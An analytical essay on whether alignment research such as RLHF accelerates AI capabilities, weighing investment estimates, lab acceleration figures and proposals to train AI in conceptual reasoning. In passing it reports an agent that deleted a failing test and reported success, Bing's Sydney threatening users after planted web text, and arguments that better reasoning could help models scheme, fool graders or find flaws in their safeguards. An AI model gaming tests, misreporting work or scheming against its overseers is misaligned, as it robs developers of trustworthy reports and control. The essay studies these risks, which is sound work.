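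Christiano does not count GPT-3 as a spillover from safety research, because the people who built it meant to advance capability. Leaving it out is fair if the question is whether to ban safety research with side effects. But an estimate of how much the safety community as a whole has sped up AI would have to include GPT-3, and would be larger.

### What ChatGPT did to investment

RLHF is the best-known example of alignment research that may have greatly sped up AI development. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published about two months after ChatGPT, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits. He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many obvious problems in cruder ways.

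Habryka found this baffling. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF.

Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. He argued that ChatGPT had caused a sensation because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary people, made it easy to try, and released it when few people realised how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

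Habryka then explained the figure by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large technology companies spent internally. He thought this total might vary by about half between years, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By this estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion of investment depended on products. ChatGPT would have to account for only 8% to 20% of that to add $10 billion, and it was by far the biggest AI product in years.

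Christiano had also objected that if Habryka's way of assigning credit were applied to GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, good chips and Google's decisions as well, the effects would add up to far more than the whole. He later noticed a flaw in this objection. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, many of them cancel out, and the typical total change is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. Many events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without their total exceeding the variation people actually see.

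Christiano and Habryka mostly stopped disagreeing about money once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. Christiano said he would probably accept an estimate of a $10 billion increase on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

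Habryka thought the $10 billion would do more harm than ordinary AI investment because companies would aim much of it directly at AGI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and arrived at an estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
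| Extra weight for money aimed at AGI | None stated | 3 to 5 times |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of this to credit to RLHF | Little | At least half |

Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes all of Habryka's range. Habryka's multiplier for AGI-directed money can therefore explain most of their disagreement about ChatGPT, but he described it as a guess. The total is also uncertain. Another commenter thought it was far too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined. An extra $10 billion would be a fifth of that, although anyone who lowers the total that much should probably lower the $10 billion too.

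After news that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. He worried more about the new competitors than about the lost weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AGI companies, and expected regulation to be harder to pass with both of them fully committed to AI. A commenter suggested that regulation would be easier to pass, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and a public alarmed by AI would support regulation. Publicity might therefore delay powerful AI as well as speed it up.

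### Whether another method would have done as well

The estimates above are for ChatGPT, and RLHF's share of the speedup depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without it. Habryka thought at least half of the effect came from RLHF, so his range implies that RLHF sped up AI development by at least 4 to 8 weeks. If supervised training on good dialogues would have caused much the same sensation, as Christiano thought, RLHF may have made a difference of only days.

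Two OpenAI models allowed a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated most highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. Commenters disagreed. One found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. Another, who used OpenAI's models most days, noticed a much bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to 002 than from 002 to 003. But 002 also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3, so the training method may not explain that jump.

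The comparison is also a poor guide to a world without any research on human feedback, because OpenAI used reviewers' ratings to train both models and only the way it used them differed. Habryka added that supervised training would have made it harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

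In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users soon got the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to insult and threaten them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, RLHF was what made such a chatbot a product that a company could sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

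Another participant thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and that supervised training on highly rated examples could have worked much better. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text for it to find, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT did not.

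One commenter suggested that supervised training and RLHF give similarly good answers at their best, but differ more in how often they give terrible ones. Companies may decide whether to release a chatbot mainly based on the terrible answers. That would explain how RLHF could make only a modest difference in ordinary comparisons but still have great commercial value. Sydney fits this suggestion, but it is only one product, and the account of its training was a guess. Its example gives some support to Habryka's view that RLHF mattered, but almost none to any particular estimate in weeks.

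Christiano later added a footnote about his own influence, because readers had interpreted the post in very different ways. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that it sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He agreed that this was in some sense a big acceleration. But he did not think that causing a ChatGPT-style awakening a week early was a major harm, partly because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk in an average week of 2018.

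RLHF may also have had a technical influence that neither of them quantified. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Christiano's colleagues had built substantial infrastructure for training language models on human feedback, and this experience may have helped developers later. But Epoch AI does not credit alignment research with the change, and the timing alone is weak evidence for a connection.

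### If someone else would have done it anyway

Companies want models that follow instructions, so someone would probably have developed a method like RLHF eventually. If so, the alignment researchers who developed it first did less harm than its commercial success suggests, and they also deserve less credit for its benefits.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how soon others would have used RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no capability-focused company had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He also recalled supporters of RLHF research telling him that it might well not happen without them, which would rule out the excuse that others would have done it anyway. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good regardless. Habryka replied that Schulman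 was partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away from the project if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial obstacle.

Another commenter concluded that RLHF research made no difference, good or bad, if others would have done the work anyway. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making something happen sooner. On this view, people should ask how much earlier a discovery came and what happened in the extra time.

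Even if a company would eventually have developed an alignment method itself, developing it earlier can give safety researchers more extra time to study it than it gives companies to profit from it. Suppose alignment researchers develop a method three years before a company would have, but models are too weak to sell for the first two years. The method then adds to sales for only one extra year, while researchers have three extra years to study the problems it leaves unsolved. Paul Christiano made a similar case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he and his colleagues developed before it had much commercial importance.

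He thought the best argument against the value of that early start was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100 in scale. In the example above, the researchers lose most of their advantage if the follow-up research cannot begin until the third year.

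### Progress stored up for later

Christiano doubts that avoiding RLHF would have slowed AI development much in the long run. If models had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and invested less, but chips and algorithms would have kept improving. Once people recognised what AI could do, spending would have risen faster from a lower level, and progress would have been more abrupt. He would much rather the first training runs for world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a cheaper run leaves more room for spending to jump.

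He expected this catching up to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down. If avoiding RLHF delayed AI by four weeks and the later rush recovered three of them, the net delay would be one week. Because he thought late safety work counts for most, the delay could even be harmful on balance, since it would give researchers more time early, when they can learn relatively little, and less time later, when they could learn a lot.

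A reader replied that people could use the delay to decide not to rush forward later, and doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment easier, since reckless developers would have it too. Both replies weaken Christiano's argument if governments or companies are likely to agree on limits. Without such limits, his argument is strongest when AI develops slowly because people don't realise what it can do, since they can quickly change their minds and invest more. A lasting shortage of chips or electricity leaves much less room for a later surge, because power stations can't be built quickly.

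This kind of ignorance was common among investors in 2018 but is much rarer now. Holding back a chatbot improvement today would therefore hide little from them, and releasing it would set off less of a rush to follow.

### Why one idea's share of investment has shrunk

AI investment has grown greatly since the dispute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. OpenAI now takes in, in less than three months, the $10 billion that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT.

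An idea that adds a fixed sum to investment therefore matters much less than it did. But an alignment method that makes every model 5% more valuable adds more money as the industry grows, so its share of the total stays the same. It still buys less time, because fast growth would soon have supplied the same money anyway. If income multiplies by G each year, a lasting increase of a fraction b brings it forward by

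ln(1 + b) / ln G years.

According to Todd, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. A lasting 5% increase in revenue would make it reach a given level about 15 days sooner at the 2024 rate, and about nine days sooner at the 2026 rate. Powerful AI would arrive sooner by a smaller amount, because it also depends on things other than money.

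### When the customer is an AI researcher

The effect on research itself has grown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the increase is hard to doubt.

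Some of this progress would look like reliability to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two or three days.

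If the agent had faked a fix, like the one that deleted a failing test and reported success, the engineer could have lost most of the two days saved. Honest reporting therefore speeds up AI research even though it doesn't add to what the agent knows. But an honest agent that couldn't find the setting wouldn't have saved the two days either. Much of Claude's improvement presumably came from greater general capability, and the success rate doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of honesty.

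AI speeds up research enough that alignment work's share of the effect would matter even if it were small. METR, an outside evaluation group, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

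If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as it once did, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. If a tenth of AI's contribution depended on alignment work, progress would be about 4% faster than without that work, which is four times the 1% limit Christiano suggested for the whole field in 2023. Alignment work at Anthropic would exceed his limit if it accounted for more than 2.5% of AI's contribution. That threshold would be just over 5% if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before.

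The figure of one tenth is invented, and nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of how much alignment research contributes. METR assessed one company, whereas Christiano was thinking of AI research in general. When METR included models from all developers, the measured acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Still, the 2.5% threshold is low enough that Christiano's 1% no longer looks like a safe upper limit for a company that uses agents this heavily.

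Even a larger percentage speed-up may shorten development by only a few weeks if little time remains. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year, though the acceleration may not continue. A 4% speed-up would shorten that year by about two weeks. But on Christiano's view of late safety work, those could be among the most valuable weeks researchers have, and each would count for more under the net-benefit rule.

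Companies also have a strong incentive to make the agents in their own laboratories reliable, even without alignment researchers' help. If an outside researcher published a method that made progress 4% faster, and a company would have found it three months later anyway, publishing it would bring powerful AI less than four days closer.

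## Whether skills useful for alignment research can be improved separately

AI agents do their best research where a machine can check the result, but some important alignment work can't be checked that way. For instance, before anyone relies on the next generation of a model, someone has to estimate how likely it is to scheme against its developers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls the tasks involved in this estimate "fuzzy", because they have no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors when judging them.

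Several researchers now propose making AI better at philosophy and strategy. Gains in capability are a side effect of RLHF and honesty training, but they are the aim of these proposals. The argument for them is that skill in philosophy and strategy helps with alignment much more than it helps with building stronger AI. That is true only if people can improve these skills without also improving most others.

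### Three proposals

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider handing nearly all the work of managing AI risk to AI systems, including strategic decisions and the alignment of their successors. They think doing this in a rush would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but that it may be the best option left if nobody can slow down. They expect weaker systems to be easier to align and less likely to scheme, so they would hand the work to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires.

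Ordinary commercial training may not produce an AI that can take over safety research early enough. A model could be dangerously good at engineering while still too poor at messy conceptual questions, or at decisions with little feedback, to rely on. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore propose improving the skills that lag behind, so that AI can take over safety research earlier relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. They accept that some general acceleration of AI progress may be unavoidable.

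Suppose that AI could take over safety research in 24 months and would become very dangerous in 26. A project that brings the takeover of safety research forward by three months and the danger forward by half a month widens the gap from 2 months to 4.5. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine AI systems that work at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy could do about ten years of human work in the extra two and a half months. But people whose work AI cannot speed up would have half a month less before AI became very dangerous, and the wider gap would be worth little if the AI were untrustworthy.

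Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggests that a strategically competent AI might realise that it is too dangerous for AI systems to build ever more capable successors, and might help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai had previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical competence, but came to think that this might be too hard. Strategy has a clearer target and builds on simpler planning skills that are easier to train. Dai warns that better strategy would also help a misaligned AI take over.

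The most developed project is a collaboration between Redwood Research and Anthropic on "conceptual reasoning", which is reasoning about questions that people have to settle mostly by argument because they can't run a decisive experiment or prove an answer. Caspar Oesterheld, one of its researchers, wants to improve beneficial skills that companies' usual training neglects or even damages (for example, by encouraging sycophancy), according to *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to the MATS research training programme.

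The project has begun with measurement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three benchmarks into one score.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Size | Weight | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position as experts did | 1,461 arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 checked constraints | 20% | 100 |
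| DTBench | Answer questions about decisions that involve predictions of its own behaviour or copies of itself | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

In one consistency check, separate copies of a model estimate the probability that A is true and the probability that both A and B are true. The second estimate should never be higher than the first. The ceiling for LMCA is about 85 because experts disagree somewhat, so the best possible overall score is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). In August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

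### The case against

One critic of these plans thought they were an unnecessary risk, though the critic did not claim they would certainly do harm. The critic mainly argued that the same weaknesses limit AI in alignment research and in AI research generally. Current models handle messy concepts badly and become unreliable when nobody can check their answers. A model without these weaknesses would be better at alignment research, but probably also at designing new kinds of AI.

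A reader doubted the second part, arguing that training a model to reason as well as a human philosopher would probably not produce the next equivalent of the attention mechanism, the component on which today's language models are built. Much AI progress seems to depend on narrower technical skills, such as running training at larger scale. The critic replied that inventing a model with lasting memory, or one that keeps learning after training, would mainly require reasoning about problems with no known answer. Neither offered measurements, but both could be right if most progress is routine and a few advances depend on new concepts.

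The critic also feared that a technique for improving one skill would be applied to other skills. A company that saw it work for philosophy could try it on research planning. Keeping the technique secret might be hard, since even a vague description could be enough for others to reproduce it.

Any general speed-up would shorten the time available to everyone else who works on AI risk. The critic's examples were campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method and developing technology to verify how people use computing power. More capable AI could make up for some of the lost time, but the critic doubted that AI from six months in the future would make it much easier to get a bill through Congress. The same AI would be very helpful to AI companies.

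This objection applies to Dai's plan too. If AI became better at lobbying, AI companies would have the best models and the most computing power, and they would probably not lobby for a pause. A researcher who had helped build a decision theory dataset for training or testing models replied that one could instead train AI to judge whether a pause is needed, which should favour whichever side is right. That answers the worry about lobbying skill, but governments would still have to believe the AI's judgement over the arguments of the companies that built it.

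Finally, the critic thought a lack of trust would delay handing alignment work to AI more than a lack of skill would, because developers still cannot reliably prevent sycophancy, and skill may come with greater general capability anyway. The dataset researcher replied that current models are already aligned enough for more skill to be useful, since Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with empirical alignment work than Opus 4.1 did.

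That example concerns experiments, whose results people can often check. Redwood Research finds that on tasks that are hard to check, the appearance of AI output is improving faster than its quality. More skilled AI could then produce bad philosophical work that is harder to recognise, which supports the critic's argument about the tasks these projects focus on.

### Whether three claims fit together

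The critic accused defenders of holding three claims that do not fit together:

- outsiders can readily make AI better at conceptual reasoning
- this skill overlaps with the skills that AI research needs
- outsiders can do little to speed up AI research, because companies have already made the easy gains

If the skills overlap and outsiders can easily improve one, the critic argued, they should be able to improve the other.

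The dataset researcher answered with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. Suppose one of these speakers wants language models to hold ethical debates in Ainu. That skill overlaps heavily with debating in English, which the speaker has no hope of improving much. But the speaker could make models much better at debating in Ainu by supplying text in the language.

Two skills can overlap heavily and still be improved separately. Suppose that a model's skill at philosophy consists of 80 points of general reasoning and 10 points specific to philosophy, while its skill at AI research consists of the same 80 points and 15 specific to research. Companies spend so much on general reasoning that an outsider can add almost nothing to it, but a good philosophy dataset might add 8 points to the neglected philosophy-specific skills. Philosophy would then rise from 90 to 98, and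 AI research would stay at 95.

So the three claims are compatible unless the outsider's work improves the shared part, and the example does not show which part a real philosophy dataset would improve. Ainu is also an unusually easy case, because a model can learn its vocabulary and grammar without reasoning any better, while philosophy is harder to separate from reasoning.

The researcher's experience with decision theory is closer to the disputed case. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 sometimes produced justifications for a choice based on the claim that 0 is greater than 1. The researcher could not remember seeing such wild errors from them in other mathematics. If the models could already compare numbers but failed to do so in an unfamiliar setting, a few examples might fix the problem without making them better at mathematics. The researcher also reports that a better prompt often improves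 a model a lot on a narrow philosophical task. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a plausible way to improve one skill separately from others.

The case for separation is also stronger for some subjects than for others. AI research depends on predictions about the world, such as whether a change in training will reduce a model's errors. Moral philosophy is about what is worth wanting, and better answers there need not improve anyone's predictions. Strategy, however, does depend on predictions about what companies, governments and AI systems will do. The researcher's argument is therefore a much stronger defense of work on moral philosophy than of Dai's proposal.

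### How far training spreads

The critic's best example of a technique that spread is adding the phrase "let's think step by step" to a prompt, which led models to write out their reasoning before they answered. This only got models to use an ability they already had, but it worked on many kinds of problems and encouraged developers to train models to reason at length.

The first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they were based on. In one case, the extra training let a model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than before, and the added length improved its results much more than the training did directly. If someone in 2022 had made models better at philosophy by asking them to reason step by step, the method would have looked harmless, but the same method soon helped with almost everything.

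Training on one kind of problem can also improve performance on other kinds. The critic points to models that did better on unrelated mathematics tests after training on logic problems. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French is another example.

People who work on AI capabilities told the dataset researcher that, at smaller scales, training on a single type of task usually improves performance only on similar tasks. The researcher regards longer reasoning and instruction-following as exceptions. When the researcher suggested a dataset for philosophy, these specialists often replied that it was too unlike customers' tasks to help much. Pretraining does improve performance on a wide range of tasks, but it needs an enormous amount of varied text. The specialists' views are useful evidence because they would profit from any wider improvement they could find, although the account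 is second-hand and gives no figures.

The examples suggest that training carries over to other tasks when it changes how a model approaches problems in general, as training in step-by-step reasoning and instruction-following does, and tends to have narrow effects when it adds knowledge of one subject. But training on a narrow subject can also teach a general habit, as the logic problems show. A philosophy dataset that taught a model to look for hidden assumptions might well improve its plans for experiments too.

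A project's output therefore matters as much as the skill it aims to improve. The researcher would avoid general training techniques and do more specific work, such as recording philosophers' discussions, building test sets, or writing instructions for one AI model to grade another's philosophy. A company could copy the idea of recording experts, but recordings of philosophers would not teach a model how to set up a training run.

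Companies may also have little use for methods designed for philosophy. In mathematics, they can generate a billion attempts at a problem and reward the only one that works, which trains a model to find ideas it would rarely have had. The same training in philosophy would be more likely to reward noise or teach the model to fool its grader, because nobody can reliably pick out the one good attempt. Developers who have an automatic check will normally prefer it to an AI grader's opinion. This argument is weaker for parts of AI research that lack a quick check, such as deciding which direction to pursue for the next year. Companies might want a good method of grading philosophical arguments for that work.

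The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives some evidence on both sides. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks when Cooper and colleagues tested them, but in each case another model from the same company scored higher on the index, so the best general model is not always the best at conceptual reasoning. However, scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, mostly without any special effort to raise them, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year. This suggests ordinary progress brings much of this skill anyway. As with the correlations in *Safetywashing*, comparing models cannot show what happens when someone trains one model specifically in philosophy.

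### What companies already do

The dataset researcher's stronger reason for expecting little acceleration is that companies already try so hard to automate AI research that an outside group would struggle to add much even if it tried to.

Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, disputes a similar argument often made about public discussion of AI, that specialists at AI companies have already had any idea an outsider might publish. Cameron D. replies that some questions have so many parts and links to other fields that specialists will not have explored every promising line of thought. This is a good objection to publishing a new theory of how models could reason, but it matters less for a collection of marked philosophy essays, whose value lies mostly in the work of marking them. Cameron D. adds that developers of open-weight models may be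 easier to help than the leading companies, and that their models could also be dangerous.

Safety researchers have less reason, though, to train a skill that companies will train anyway. Carlsmith expects market pressure to make AI good at conceptual work because ordinary science needs it, and he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. He is less optimistic about philosophy and speculation about the future, where people have a worse record of judging one another's work. The best case for training skills separately is therefore limited to such subjects, and the work should be done soon, before general progress makes AI good at them anyway.

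### Skills that help an AI to take power

The dataset researcher is more worried about skills that would help an AI take power but that no company is trying to train. An outsider could make a large difference to these skills, for the same reason that an outsider could teach a model Ainu. For example, training a model to analyse safety plans could make it much better at finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it.

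williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, makes this the central objection. On williawa's account, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and their poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops that misalignment from turning into scheming. This is plausible, since to scheme without any prompting a model has to work out what it wants, realise that its developers might change its aims, and conclude that it should behave well for now. Better conceptual reasoning would help with each of these steps.

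This objection is nearly the opposite of the earlier one. The critic feared that conceptual reasoning is too closely tied to general capability to improve alone, whereas williawa considers it almost independent of both general capability and the abilities needed for a successful takeover. If williawa is right, a project could pass Hendrycks's test for capability spillover and still make AI more dangerous, by making a model scheme at a capability level where people could otherwise have used it safely. Developers would then get less safety work out of AI before they had to stop trusting it.

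Defenders of the project also consider scheming a bigger drawback than any effect on timelines, but they expect better conceptual reasoning to help safety more than it helps scheming. No experiment supports either estimate, and both depend on how misaligned the models are to begin with, since a well-aligned model would use the same skill to find faults in its own successors. Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so it offers no protection if they have not.

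### A result that could settle the dispute

The critic said they would change their mind if they saw cases in which someone improved a narrow skill in a language model without relying on a more general mechanism that others could use elsewhere.

1. Make two copies of one model. Train one on philosophy or strategy, and the other on the same amount of ordinary material.
2. Compare them on conceptual problems that neither could have seen. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest unpublished research from groups such as MIRI.
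3. Compare them on AI research, including tasks such as choosing which experiments to run.
4. Give the method to a team that wants to speed up general research, and see whether it can adapt it.

A large gain on the second step with almost none on the third would show that the training itself had stayed narrow. Only the last step addresses the critic's fear that someone will reuse the method. Repeated failures by well-funded teams with a strong incentive to succeed would be strong evidence that reuse is impossible, though one team's failure would not prove it. The phrase "Let's think step by step" would have failed this test quickly, because anyone could paste it into a prompt about mathematics.

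The second step is hard to do well. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a model trained to match those ratings might learn Cooper's judgement rather than better reasoning. Cooper and colleagues reduced this risk by having four to six people independently rate about 50 of the arguments. Unpublished research would be another check, but people would still have to judge whether a model had improved on it.

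The fourth step could itself speed up AI, since it involves giving the method to the people most likely to exploit it. A company that already has the method could run the test internally. That would limit the spread to its competitors, but the company could still use the result itself.

None of these steps would address the concern of williawa, who expects the skill to be separate and dangerous. That would also require testing the two copies for deception, sabotage and the ability to find holes in safeguards. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* proposes measurements of this kind, such as whether training a model to give more consistent probabilities also makes it more willing or able to deceive. A model that passed could still be hiding what it had learned, and more effective training would make this harder to rule out.
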